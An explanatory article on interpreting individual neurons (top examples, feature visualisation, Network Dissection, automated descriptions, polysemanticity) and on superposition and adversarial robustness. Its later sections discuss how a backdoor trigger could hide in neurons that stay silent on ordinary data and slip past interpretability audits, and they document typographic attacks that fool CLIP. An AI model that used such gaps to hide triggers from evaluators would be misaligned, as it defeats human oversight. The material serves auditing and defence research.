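The simplest method, which researchers were already using in 2013, is to run a large collection of images or texts through the network, pick out the ten or so that activate a neuron most, and describe the neuron by what they have in common.

Researchers say a neuron "fires" when its activation is high. In 2021 OpenAI studied what made individual neurons fire in CLIP, its model for matching pictures with captions. One neuron fired for photographs of spiders, for the written word "spider" and for the comic-book hero Spider-Man, whether drawn or in costume.

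The ten images that activate a neuron most strongly can mislead because they are extreme cases. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, the full study of CLIP's neurons, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) therefore also sampled images at every level of activation and labelled them without seeing how strongly each one activated the neuron. One neuron fired most strongly for the flags and country names of a region of Africa. A description based on the top ten images would have missed that its medium activations, which are far more common, mostly tracked the ethnicity of the people in the picture.

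Even examining a neuron's full range of activations doesn't show how often it fails to respond strongly to its apparent subject. More than 90% of the images that drove another neuron above 30 standard deviations were related to Donald Trump. An evaluator can tell from this what a very strong activation usually means, but not how many pictures of Trump fail to produce one.

### Synthesising an input

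The evaluator can also compute an input instead of searching for one. Starting from random noise, they repeat a small step:

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + α · ∇ₓ a(xₜ)

Here a(xₜ) is the neuron's activation on the image xₜ. This method is close to the projected-gradient attack, but it uses the neuron's activation in place of the loss and has no limit ε. The resulting image, called a feature visualisation, is often strange but recognisable.

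Synthesised images can settle questions that collected images leave open. A well-known neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 fires for cat faces and for the fronts of cars. Goh and colleagues concluded that it responds to two different things, rather than to one shape that both have, such as eyes or headlights. They reported that the synthesised images contained a complete cat's head with whiskers, and also the chrome and corners of a car.

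The synthetic image for a neuron like that can also jumble both things together or show only one. Goh and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier on the network's activations, to recognise a theme such as faces or written text. They then steered the synthesis towards that theme to examine the neuron's response to each theme separately.

Text is harder to synthesise because there is no token halfway between "cat" and "car", so small adjustments don't produce readable text. *Feature textualization* gets around this by optimising a list of numbers freely and then comparing it with the lists that represent real words. *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization* (2023) applies this method to BERT, an early language model from Google. Tigges and colleagues had more success with an AI agent that wrote ordinary text to match a neuron's description.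 The text made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

### Network Dissection

People who look for a pattern in ten pictures usually find one. Network Dissection, which David Bau and colleagues published in 2017, measures what a neuron responds to instead of relying on that judgement. It requires images in which people have outlined every object, part, material and colour. It works on image networks that apply each neuron at every position, so each neuron produces a map of activations for each image.

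The procedure sets a threshold so high that the neuron exceeds it at only 0.5% of positions, and marks the area above it in every image. It then compares the marked area with the outlines for each concept:

overlap score = area inside both / area inside at least one

Suppose a neuron marks 4,000 pixels across the whole set, the outlines of lamps cover 6,000, and 2,000 pixels are in both. Together they cover 8,000 pixels, so the score is 2,000 / 8,000 = 0.25. The neuron gets the label of the concept with the highest score, if that score is above 0.04. This threshold is lenient, because a neuron can be labeled "lamp" even though most of the area it marks contains no lamp.

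Anyone who repeats the measurement gets the same answer, which is an advantage over judging a neuron by looking at pictures. But the method can only assign labels from its list. If nobody has outlined yellow post-its in the images, a neuron that detects them will get some other label, such as "yellow", or none.

### Descriptions written and scored by a language model

A large language model has far too many neurons for people to describe by hand. In 2023 a project at OpenAI had one language model describe the neurons of another. The describing model received passages of text with a neuron's activation on each token, and wrote a short description of what the neuron responds to. Another language model, called the simulator, received only the description and some passages, and guessed the activation on each token. The description's score was the correlation between the guesses and the real activations,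 where 1 meant a perfect prediction and 0 a useless one.

A description's score matters more than how convincing it sounds. If a neuron fires on football results but not on tennis, "fires on words about sport" sounds convincing, but it leads to wrong predictions about tennis, which lower the score.

Tigges and colleagues tested their descriptions of neurons in the open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in several ways. In the easiest test, a judge model read a description and guessed whether the neuron would fire in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. In a harder test, the researchers switched the neuron off, which damaged the model's predictions, and then substituted activations that a model had guessed from the description. For strong activations, this undid 73% as much damage as the best possible substitution of this kind would have.

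The 95% figure is less impressive for a neuron that seldom fires. If the neuron fires in one passage out of 10,000, and the judge errs on 5% of passages whether or not it fires, then out of a million passages the judge would correctly pick 95 of the 100 in which the neuron fires and wrongly pick about 50,000 others. The description would still be a useful hint, but an evaluator could not use it in place of running the model.

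### Reading what a neuron adds to the output

An evaluator of a language model can also ask what a neuron does when it fires. Let w be the fixed vector that it adds to the residual stream, scaled by its activation. The model's final step has one vector uₜ for every token t in its vocabulary, and uses it to work out how probable that token is. The neuron's direct effect on the score of token t is therefore

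activation × (uₜ · w)

where uₜ · w means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results. The tokens with the highest values are the ones that the neuron promotes.

*Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers* describes a neuron in the language model GPT-J that promotes words such as "swim", "fishes" and "water". When the researchers fed pictures into the model through an added layer, the same neuron was most active on areas that contained water, which matches the words it promotes.

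An automated description of the texts that activate a neuron doesn't always reveal what the neuron does. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron that promotes "John", but the automated description of the texts that activate it does not mention the name. The neuron promotes "John" when its activation is negative, so it adds −w, and an evaluator who interpreted w itself would get the effect backwards.

The formula for the direct effect leaves out the later layers, which may change the meaning of w before it reaches the output. Shone and Dunlap use the J-lens, a tool that estimates how a small change at one layer affects the model further on, averaged over many positions in many texts. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that some positions add enough noise to spoil the average. Their improved version sorts activations into groups, estimates the effect for each group separately,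 and mostly discards the groups that give poor readings.

A neuron's weights give further clues without any text. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) compares the direction that a neuron detects with the direction that it writes. Some neurons, which the paper calls enrichment neurons, write more of what they detected, while depletion neurons remove it. In all 12 models examined, enrichment neurons dominated the early and middle layers, and later layers leaned more towards depletion. This comparison can tell an evaluator whether a neuron strengthens or removes what it detects, but not what it detects.

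### Why some neurons seem to have several jobs

The cat-and-car neuron is polysemantic, and CLIP has such neurons too. Goh and colleagues checked a sample of 50 neurons from a late layer of CLIP and judged 76% interpretable, 18% polysemantic with interpretable parts, and 6% uninterpretable. Because the sample was small, the true share of interpretable neurons could be anywhere from 64% to 88%.

The problem looked much worse in language models. Anthropic concluded in 2023 that the neuron was not a natural unit for human understanding. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that features share neurons when a network has more features than neurons. If the sharing is arbitrary, an evaluator who knows one feature a neuron responds to can't infer the others. Much of the field therefore stopped interpreting individual neurons and trained sparse autoencoders, separate networks that split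 activations into a larger number of features.

But some odd combinations make sense once you know how the neuron developed. Goh and colleagues found a CLIP neuron that responds to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip, which have little in common except a few letters. Cammarata, a co-author of that study, now thinks most apparent polysemanticity arises when a neuron starts with one pattern and develops offshoots of it during training. One neuron first detected "iy", then also "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron would think the combination was arbitrary.

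Cammarata also helped discover the circuit in InceptionV1 that first convinced many researchers of superposition, and now says they misread it. A car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons, as if the network had stored it there for later use, but no later neuron uses it. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of the original InceptionV1 were easy to interpret. In a version with an improved architecture but the same size and training data, Cammarata judged 99 to 100% of the last-layer neurons easy to interpret. This suggests at least some of the difficulty of interpreting neurons came from the original network's design.

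### The dispute in numbers

The published share of readable neurons in language models ranges from almost none to almost all. The figures come from different models and measure different things. Cammarata counts each neuron twice, once for each sign, because neurons in recent models can have positive or negative activations. Each sign is called a pole.

| Source | What the researchers counted | Result |
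|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 2023 project, as reported by Cammarata | neurons that were interpretable by the most generous measure | about 1.7% |
| Cammarata, October 2026 | neuron poles in Qwen3-32B with one main job | about 90% |
| Tigges and colleagues, November 2026 | correct guesses about firing, against random text | 95% |
| Shone and Dunlap, November 2026 | sampled cases in which a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once | about 1% or fewer |

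The difference between 1.7% and 90% doesn't measure progress, because the models and tests were different. The 2023 project studied GPT-2 XL, a much older model, and tested whether a description predicted a neuron's activations. Cammarata tests whether a neuron's activations belong together, which is easier to pass. A neuron can have one main function that a person recognises at once, even if a short description predicts its activations badly.

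Cammarata warns that the 90% comes from preliminary audits and depends on the threshold for ignoring weak activations and on what counts as one thing. Another 7% or so of poles have two related uses, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. Some apparent second uses were artifacts of the audit tool. For example, a neuron for the Titanic seemed to have unrelated uses because the tool looked only at the preceding text and missed that the next word was often "boat".

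Shone and Dunlap's result is compatible with a great deal of polysemanticity, since a neuron may fire on a hundred unrelated texts and still add one concept each time. The result helps an evaluator work out what a neuron does to the output. It is less helpful for finding a trigger, because the evaluator then has to know which inputs activate the neuron.

Tigges and colleagues offer evidence that most activations have little effect on a model's predictions. They studied a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few groups of neurons called experts. When they set the weakest 92.2% of activations in the chosen experts to zero, the model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token, rose by only 2.9%. If an evaluator can ignore those activations, far fewer remain to interpret.

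Two weeks later, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the measurement on 23 open models, again fixing the rise in loss at 2.9%. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so it still needed more neurons for each token.

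| Model family | Sizes compared (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

inneratom-ai also questions the original figure. Tigges and colleagues had left one expert untouched, the one that processes every token. Counting it, their method keeps about 18% of the active neurons instead of 7.8%. Ranking all the neurons together brings the figure down to 12%. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the apparent tidiness came from the router, which sends similar tokens to the same expert. A neuron that only ever receives similar tokens will naturally look selective. Nobody has yet run that check on the model that Tigges and colleagues used.

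The reply measured how many neurons matter and left the testing of Cammarata's 90% figure to a later study, so none of this refutes the claim that a person can understand most neurons one at a time. But at ten seconds per description, a person would need about 33 days without a break to read the descriptions of the 286,000 neurons that the largest Gemma 3 model needs for one token.

In practice, an evaluator would look only at the neurons that most affect a particular answer. Arora and colleagues built a method that traces these neurons using gradients. The method makes the job manageable when the evaluator already has a suspicious answer to explain, but an evaluator looking for a backdoor usually doesn't have one yet.

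### Descriptions that change with the data

Researchers base most descriptions of neurons on ordinary images and texts, but an attacker can use other inputs. This dependence on data is a problem even without an attacker, as Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues found when they tried to confirm their own interpretations (*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, 2021).

Researchers ran 624,712 sentences from four collections through BERT and looked at the ten that most strongly activated each neuron. For neuron 221, the top sentences from a collection of Quora questions asked what particular songs meant. Those from one Wikipedia-based collection began with dates and described historical events, and those from novels described people pulling out documents, a business card or a walkie-talkie. Someone who saw only one of these sets could have confidently described what the neuron responds to, but each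 set would have led to a different description.

Unit 221 was typical of the units studied, which showed an average of 2.5 distinct patterns each across the four collections. Two annotators both saw a pattern in 80% of the sets of top sentences for single units, in 82% of the sets for random mixtures of units, and in only 14% of the sets of randomly chosen sentences. So the patterns were mostly real, but they gave little information about the units. BERT places similar sentences close together, and the sentences that lie furthest out in any direction tend to be neighbours. Each collection also occupies its own region, so the group of neighbours that lies furthest out differs between collections.

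These units were the 768 numbers in BERT's final list for each sentence, which corresponds to the residual stream. Cammarata and Tigges and colleagues study a different kind of unit, so the result doesn't overturn the 2026 findings. Bolukbasi and colleagues also left open the possibility that some things in BERT have a stable meaning. For 1.9% of the pairs of a unit and a common word, the word became steadily more frequent or steadily less frequent in all four collections as the unit's activation rose, which is far more pairs than chance would produce.

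They advised testing every interpretation on several collections of text. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) follows this advice by using The Pile, a large mixture of different kinds of text, and by studying only neurons that promote one particular next token. These neurons should behave more consistently. The paper concedes that the illusion could still occur if a neuron's strongest activations all came from one kind of text.

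More varied text will not necessarily help against an attacker, since every collection of natural text leaves out the strings that attackers make up. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) raised this objection to the work of Cammarata and of Tigges and colleagues. The author asked which texts their results depend on, and called for tests on gibberish, rare tokens that make models misbehave, and jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training). The post also sensibly proposes that an explanation should, at a minimum, predict the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does.

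### Neurons that stay silent

A neuron that detects a secret trigger might never fire on ordinary data. The ten passages that came closest to activating it would then have little to do with the trigger. Worse, a judge would count the description "this neuron never fires" as a success, because it would correctly predict the neuron's activation on every ordinary passage.

Removing weak activations can also hide a neuron's response to a rare trigger. The 2.9% rise in loss is an average over ordinary text. If a trigger appears once in a billion tokens, or not at all, deleting the activations it causes has almost no effect on that average. The test is therefore no evidence that the deleted activations are harmless on an attacker's input.

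A model with a million neurons has two million poles. If 2 to 4% of them can't be explained, that is 40,000 to 80,000 poles, and an attacker who can edit the weights might need only a few.

Some methods depend less on the data. Gibson (2025), in *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, studied the first layer of GPT2-Small, a small early language model. Some of its attention heads, the separate parts of an attention layer, spread their attention widely and largely regardless of content. These heads calculate each token's contribution by dividing by a total that stays nearly constant for a given kind of text. Gibson measured these totals on a single text and treated them as fixed, which made the heads' combined output approximately a weighted sum over the surrounding tokens. The weights alone then showed which tokens increase a given neuron's activation.

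This method found hundreds of neurons that respond to the surrounding context. It uses the text only to supply the totals, so it can find a neuron that doesn't fire on that text, as an evaluator looking for silent neurons would want. But the simplification works because the first layer comes directly after the tokens, and a backdoor can just as well use a deeper layer.

An evaluator can synthesise inputs that activate a neuron even if no data set contains the trigger, although a search that starts from a description of ordinary text may start in the wrong place. The evaluator can also read the vector that a silent neuron would add. A vector that promotes "speed limit 100" is worth noting, but such a neuron can have a legitimate use in a sign classifier. Comparing a fine-tuned model with its original helps to distinguish harmful neurons from legitimate ones, and Shone and Dunlap report that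 neurons helped an auditor to find hidden behaviours in this way. An attacker who knows about the inspection may also manipulate the neurons' descriptions.

A network can also recognise something without having a specific neuron for it. CLIP can often tell that a photograph is from San Francisco, and sometimes which neighbourhood it is from. OpenAI searched for a San Francisco neuron but found neither one nor a neat combination of neurons for "California" and "city". A network may therefore still respond to yellow post-its even if an evaluator finds no neuron for them.

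### Fooling CLIP with a paper label

Studying what individual neurons respond to has exposed at least one serious weakness. Goh and colleagues noticed that many CLIP neurons respond both to an object and to words about it. One neuron fires for piggy banks and also for "price", "cheap" and dollar signs. Another fires for waste containers and for the words "trash", "waste" and "garbage". If written words can activate the same neuron as the object, someone might change how CLIP classifies a picture by writing on it.

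The researchers tried this by sticking handwritten labels with the wrong name on everyday objects, such as an apple, and the labels often changed CLIP's answer. To measure how often, they automated the attack by printing a word at the same eight places on each of 1,000 test photographs. They counted a success when the intended class became CLIP's first choice. Without the words, CLIP got 74.2% of photographs right.

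| Class the attack aimed at | Text on the photograph | How the researchers found the text | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| waste container | "trash" | reading neurons | 95.4% |
| great white shark | "shark" | trying out class names | 62.2% |
| Siamese cat | "meow" | reading neurons | 46.5% |
| piggy bank | three dollar signs | reading neurons | 36.4% |

The text changed only about 7 to 8% of the pixels, but it changed them by far more than the usual ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 allows. The attacker doesn't need the model's weights or gradients, or a computer.

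Only some of the successful attacks on CLIP relied on interpreting its neurons. According to the contribution notes of Goh and colleagues, Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, first observed that it was learning to read, and he proposed the attacks once the team discovered that it used text to classify images. Chelsea Voss then carried out the tests. Some of the successful words, including "iPod", "pizza" and "rifle", came from trying short class names, which requires no interpretation. But that search would never have produced "meow" or a row of dollar signs, because neither is a class name. Those candidates came from reading neurons, and an ordinary behavioural test then confirmed that they worked.

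The weakness was also unusually easy to see. Many pictures on the internet contain written words, so the images that most activated CLIP's neurons already showed the evidence. Nobody had tried to hide it, whereas a planted trigger would not appear so readily among a neuron's ten most activating images.

Understanding the mechanism later helped with the defence. *Towards Mechanistic Defenses Against Typographic Attacks in CLIP* (2025) traces the effect to a set of attention heads that pass on information about written text, and switches them off without retraining the model. This improved accuracy by up to 22.06% on photographs with misleading words and reduced it by less than 1% on ordinary ones. The modified model is worse at reading, so it is a reasonable choice for diagnosing skin lesions but not for recognising road signs with words on them.

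## What an attack does to neurons, and whether shared neurons make it easier

The faint pixel changes of an ordinary evasion attack affect the output through the neurons, just as the paper labels that fooled CLIP did. Researchers have measured how these changes alter activations, and some of them think attacks are easier when features share neurons. If they are right, an evaluator could learn something about a network's robustness from how it stores its features.

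### Activations before and after an attack

In *Interpretability-Guided Test-Time Adversarial Defense*, Kulkarni and Weng (2024) compared neuron activations in five CIFAR-10 classifiers before and after an attack. They first ranked the neurons in a layer by their importance to each class. One ranking method was to switch a neuron off and measure how far a class's score fell on average. They then ran a 50-step projected-gradient attack and averaged the changes in activation over the five networks.

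| Neurons | Change in successful attacks | Change in failed attacks |
|---|---|---|
| important to the true class | −33.3% | −48.3% |
| important to the wrong class that the network chose | +32.6% | none chosen |
| important to other classes | +0.2% | −4.5% |
| important to no class | −0.2% | −11.7% |

In a successful attack, activation moves from the true class's neurons to those of one wrong class, and the rest hardly change. Failed attacks lowered activation in every group of neurons on average, but in two of the five networks, activation rose in neurons important to other classes, by 5.1% and 13.4%. Failed attacks also lowered activation in the true class's neurons more, on average, than successful ones did, so an evaluator who watched only those neurons could easily mistake a failed attack for a successful one.

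Part of this pattern follows from how the class scores are calculated. They are weighted sums of the last layer's activations, so near the output a network can't change its answer unless neurons that favour another class gain on those that favour the true one. All five networks had been through adversarial training, and undefended networks may behave differently.

Kulkarni and Weng built a defence on these measurements. The network classifies an image once, then classifies it again with nearly all neurons switched off except the 50 most important to its first answer. This is meant to stop activation from moving to another class. In one network, the defence raised robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 56.2% to 59.6%. Keeping 50 random neurons made almost no difference, so the ranking did find neurons that matter. But if an attack makes the first answer wrong, the second pass keeps the wrong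 neurons. Against a set of nine attacks, six of them computed on the undefended network, the gain was even smaller, at 1.8 percentage points. That gain disappeared when the researchers left out the random noise they normally add before the first pass, although the gain under AutoAttack was still 2.4 points.

### Scoring robustness neuron by neuron

Several groups have tried to score a network's robustness from its neurons. The most direct score is the average change in a neuron's activation under attack, which Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks with Neuron Sensitivity*, call neuron sensitivity:

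sensitivity = average of |a(x′) − a(x)|

Here a(x) is the activation on the original image and a(x′) is the activation on the adversarial example. If a neuron goes from 2.0 to 2.6 on one image and from 1.0 to 0.8 on another, its sensitivity is 0.4.

Zhang and colleagues expected the most sensitive neurons to contribute most to the wrong answer, but the rankings by sensitivity and by contribution agreed only modestly, with an average correlation of 0.43 on CIFAR-10. The sensitivity score was more useful for comparing networks. In the last convolutional layer of an ordinary classifier, an attack with an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 changed activations by an average of 188% of their original size. With adversarial training, the average change was 66%, and accuracy under attack was 37.2%, compared with 0.1% for the ordinary classifier.

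But an evaluator has to attack the network before calculating the score. If gradient masking defeats the attack, the neurons will look insensitive whether or not the network is robust. And an evaluator who already has the adversarial examples can count how many of them worked instead.

Suri and Evans (2020), in *One Neuron to Fool Them All*, proposed a score that needs no attack. They asked how far a single neuron's activation would have to change, with all the others fixed, before the network gave a different answer. For neurons in the layer just before the class scores, the answer is a simple division:

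Δ = (winning score − score of another class) / (neuron's weight for the other class − its weight for the winner)

If the winning class leads by 2 points and the neuron's weights for the two classes differ by 0.5, its activation has to change by 4 to erase the lead. This required change is Δ, and a neuron with a small Δ is sensitive. The certified radius is also a lead divided by a slope, but it covers the whole path from the pixels to the scores, while Δ leaves out how far an attacker can move the neuron's activation by changing pixels.

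That omission may explain the score's main failure. Δ had much the same distribution in an ordinary CIFAR-10 network as in an adversarially trained one, although the ordinary network was far easier to fool. Removing sensitive neurons didn't help either. When Suri and Evans removed the most sensitive 20%, accuracy fell by 9 percentage points and robustness by 3.

Suri and Evans searched for small pixel changes that would give the same output as changing one sensitive neuron by an amount Δ. The value of Δ was more useful for choosing targets. They also trained a network so that its neurons were less sensitive, and ran the same attacks on it.

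| CIFAR-10 network | Accuracy on unaltered images | Full attack succeeds | Attack on one neuron succeeds | At least one of 16 single-neuron attacks succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary training | 93.0% | 99.9% | 34.1% | 99.9% |
| adversarial training (ℓ∞) | 78.3% | 50.7% | 15.7% | 47.9% |
| training for low sensitivity | 92.9% | 49.5% | 27.4% | 66.9% |

The low-sensitivity network in the last row was easier to fool than the one with adversarial training, although Suri and Evans describe it as the more robust of the two. The full attack fooled it slightly less often than the adversarially trained network, and it gives up almost no accuracy. But the single-neuron attacks fooled it 66.9% of the time, so the full attack must have missed many adversarial examples. A full attack that does worse than a narrower one is a warning sign of the same kind as those for gradient masking.

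Class selectivity measures how strongly a neuron prefers one class:

selectivity = (highest class average − average over the other classes) / (sum of the two)

A neuron with an average activation of 3 on cats and 1 on everything else has a class selectivity of 0.5. In *Linking average- and worst-case perturbation robustness via class selectivity and dimensionality*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) added a training term that pushed selectivity up or down, to test whether selectivity affects robustness or is only correlated with it. Networks with higher selectivity were more robust to gradient attacks, and gradient masking did not fully explain this. Adversarial training also raised selectivity without the extra term.

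Selectivity had the opposite effect when images had ordinary damage, such as blur. Reducing selectivity raised one network's accuracy on damaged images from 13.5% to 17%. Selectivity made no difference on unaltered photographs collected because they fool classifiers. A high selectivity score could therefore be good or bad depending on what the network will face, and nobody has a way to convert the score into a robust accuracy. All these experiments used convolutional image classifiers.

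### How overlapping features add up

These scores describe neurons but don't explain why tiny changes to an image can affect them so much. One proposed explanation is superposition, in which features share neurons. Cammarata thinks researchers have sometimes misdiagnosed superposition, but the mathematics still holds wherever features overlap.

Suppose each feature i has a direction vᵢ, a list with one number per neuron, scaled to length 1. The layer's activations are the sum of these directions, each multiplied by the strength aᵢ of its feature:

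h = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + a₃v₃ + …

To find out how strongly feature j is present, a later layer multiplies h by vⱼ, number by number, and adds up the results. This gives

reading of feature j = aⱼ + Σᵢ≠ⱼ aᵢ (vᵢ · vⱼ)

The first term is the feature's real strength. The second is interference, which adds up every other feature's strength times its overlap vᵢ · vⱼ with feature j. Two directions at right angles have an overlap of 0 and don't interfere. But a layer with 400 neurons has room for only 400 directions at right angles to one another, so if it has to hold more features than that, some must overlap. Two random directions in such a layer typically overlap by about 0.05.

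Now suppose that 1,000 other features each overlap with feature j by 0.05, and an attacker raises each of them by 0.02. Every one of them shifts the reading by only 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001, but together they shift it by

1,000 × 0.001 = 1

The network now reads feature j as fully present, although the attacker has not changed it. If some overlaps are negative, the attacker lowers those features instead, and the total is the same. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically shift the reading by about 0.03. This fits the 2013 finding by Szegedy and colleagues that random noise did far less damage than calculated changes.

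How much overlap helps the attacker depends on how the limit measures distance. If the limit is 0.02 for each feature, as with an ℓ∞ distance, changing feature j itself shifts its reading by only 0.02, so overlap makes the attack 50 times as strong. If the limit is on ℓ2 distance, the same 1,000 changes add up to a distance of about 0.63. An attacker who changed only feature j by that amount would shift its reading by 0.63, so overlap makes the attack less than twice as strong. Both calculations assume that the attacker can change every feature separately. In a photograph, each pixel affects many features at once, so a real attacker has less freedom.

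A network can tolerate interference on ordinary inputs because few features are active at a time. Each reading can also have a negative bias, so that the nonlinear function turns small amounts of interference into zero. But the attacker combines many small changes in a way that almost never occurs in natural images, and together they are large enough to exceed the bias.

A neuron can be polysemantic even when the features it responds to don't interfere. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, point out that rotating the feature directions is enough to produce such a neuron. Suppose that in a layer of two neurons, feature A has the direction (0.71, 0.71) and feature B has the direction (0.71, −0.71). Both neurons respond to both features, but the overlap between the two directions is 0.71 × 0.71 − 0.71 × 0.71 = 0, so the features don't interfere. Finding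 many polysemantic neurons therefore doesn't by itself reveal a weakness.

Overlap is unavoidable in some places. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples. The image classifier ResNet-18 calculates 1,000 class scores from 512 numbers, and the language model Llama 3 8B calculates scores for more than 128,000 tokens from 4,096 numbers.

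### Small networks with known features

In 2022 Nelson Elhage and colleagues suggested that interference could cause adversarial examples, and tested the idea in toy models, which are networks simple and small enough that researchers know every feature. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, repeated and extended the experiment. Their network compresses 100 numbers, each standing for one feature, into 20 neurons and is trained to reproduce the original 100. When all the features are active at once, the network leaves out most of them. When each feature is usually zero, the network learns to represent more features than it has neurons.

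Gorton and Lewis trained 30 of these networks on data with different shares of active features. They changed each input by up to 10% of the average input's length, in the direction that most damaged the reproduction. Networks with more features per neuron were generally more vulnerable. The correlation between features per neuron and vulnerability was about 0.99 with the attack that Elhage and colleagues had used.

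The one exception was that vulnerability dropped in networks that stored their features in pairs pointing in opposite directions. Each feature then interferes with only one other, and it pushes that one's reading below zero, where the nonlinear function removes it. A network's vulnerability therefore depends on how its features are arranged as well as how many it stores per neuron.

The experiment also has a weakness, because making features rarer changes the inputs as well as the network. Gorton and Lewis argue that this should have hidden the effect rather than exaggerated it. They also tested the reverse effect by giving the toy networks adversarial training, which reduced the number of features per neuron while the data stayed the same. In the example they examined closely, the ordinary network had about twice as much interference as the robust one.

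Stevinson and colleagues built a toy classifier in which overlap was the only possible weakness. Each input number is evidence for one class, and the right answer is the class with the most total evidence. Anyone can recalculate the right answer after an attack to check whether the changed input still belongs to its original class. The network has to pass its evidence through fewer neurons than there are classes.

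When the network had as many neurons as classes, it represented the classes at right angles to each other. 1,000 attacks produced no adversarial examples, because any change to the input that altered the network's answer also altered the correct answer. When the network had fewer neurons than classes, attacks succeeded, and robust accuracy fell steadily as the researchers added classes to a layer of fixed size. This is the best evidence that superposition alone can make a network vulnerable.

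Stevinson and colleagues also calculated the best possible attack from the weights and compared it with the attacks that the projected-gradient method found. With 90 classes and 30 neurons, the two directions had a similarity of 0.92, where 1 is identical and random directions score 0. This close agreement was to be expected because the toy network is linear, so its gradient follows from the same weights as the calculated attack.

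Attacks designed for one network often work on another, and nobody has fully explained why. In their experiments, networks with different random starting weights arranged their classes differently when the evidence for different classes was unrelated in the training data, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When neighbouring classes tended to occur together, the networks learned nearly the same arrangement and 98% transferred.

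### Larger image classifiers

Nobody has a list of the features in a real classifier, so researchers must estimate superposition indirectly. Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders, which rebuild a layer's activations from a limited number of learned features. They reasoned that a layer with less superposition should be easier to rebuild. They compared versions of ResNet-18 adversarially trained on ImageNet at different strengths. When allowed the same number of features, the autoencoders made smaller errors on the more robust versions.

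Gorton and Lewis could not think of any explanation for this except reduced superposition, but there is at least one other possible explanation. Leavitt and Morcos cite earlier work in which adversarial training made a network's activations vary in fewer dimensions. Such activations would be easier to reconstruct even if the features overlapped as much as before.

In the last stage of ResNet-18, an ordinary image activated an average of about 126 features learned by the same autoencoders, while an image altered by a projected-gradient attack activated about 351. This increase would be expected if the attack nudges many unrelated features at once. A weaker, single-step attack raised the number only to 128. But an autoencoder may also need extra features because the activations are unlike those it was trained to reconstruct, so the higher count is only suggestive evidence that the attack affects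 many unrelated features.

Stevinson and colleagues controlled the overlap directly, though only between classes. They trained vision transformers, which are image classifiers built like language models, with a narrow layer just before the class scores. For each successful attack, they recorded how the altered pixels changed the score of every class other than the original and the target. For example, an attack that made a model classify a truck as a car also raised the score for "ship" and lowered the one for "horse". They checked whether the overlaps between the classes predicted these changes.

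| Data set | Width of the narrow layer | Correlation between predicted and actual side effects | Accuracy on unaltered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 2 | 0.89 | 58.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5 | 0.59 | 87.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 0.16 | 89.3% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 20 | 0.61 | 66.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 0.34 | 70.2% |

The correlation of 0.89 comes from an extreme network, in which just two numbers determine ten class scores. The scores can hardly move independently, so strong side effects are almost inevitable. In the network with ten numbers for ten classes, the overlaps predicted very little, yet attacks still succeeded with changes of no more than 2/255 per colour value. Something other than overlap between classes must have made those attacks possible, perhaps overlap between features in earlier layers, which the experiment did not measure, or something unrelated to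 overlap.

Training can squeeze the classes together even without a narrow layer. Stevinson and colleagues trained more CIFAR-10 networks with increasing weight decay, a common setting that keeps weights small. As they raised it, the number of dimensions the activations used fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. An evaluator therefore can't rule out crowding just because a layer is wide.

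Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial examples but not necessary, which seems a fair reading of their results. The toy classifier supports the claim that superposition is sufficient, and the CIFAR-10 network with ten numbers gives some reason to believe that it isn't necessary.

### When adversarial training adds features

In *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) tested a range of image classifiers and found that adversarial training often increases the overlap between features. This counts against the idea that overlap is the main reason networks are easy to fool, because adversarial training should then reduce it everywhere.

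They also used sparse autoencoders, but counted features instead of measuring errors. Let pᵢ be the share of all activation that belongs to learned feature i. The number of effective features is

F = e^H, where H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

If four features have equal shares of the activation, F = 4. If one has 97% and the others have 1% each, F is only about 1.2. Dividing F by the number of neurons gives the measure of superposition. In toy models, where the researchers could check the true value, this measure had a correlation of 0.94 with it.

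The effect of adversarial training on the number of effective features depended on the difficulty of the task and the capacity of the network. The number as much as doubled on two-class tasks and fell by up to 60% on ten-class tasks. Networks with 8 neurons in their hidden layer lost features on every task, while networks with 512 gained them even with ten classes. In ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, early layers lost up to half their features, while the number in late layers grew to as much as four times what it had been.

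This seems to contradict Gorton and Lewis, who found signs of less superposition in robust versions of the same type of network. But they used ImageNet, a far harder task, and Bereska and colleagues would expect features to disappear on hard tasks. The studies also use different measures, so both results could be right.

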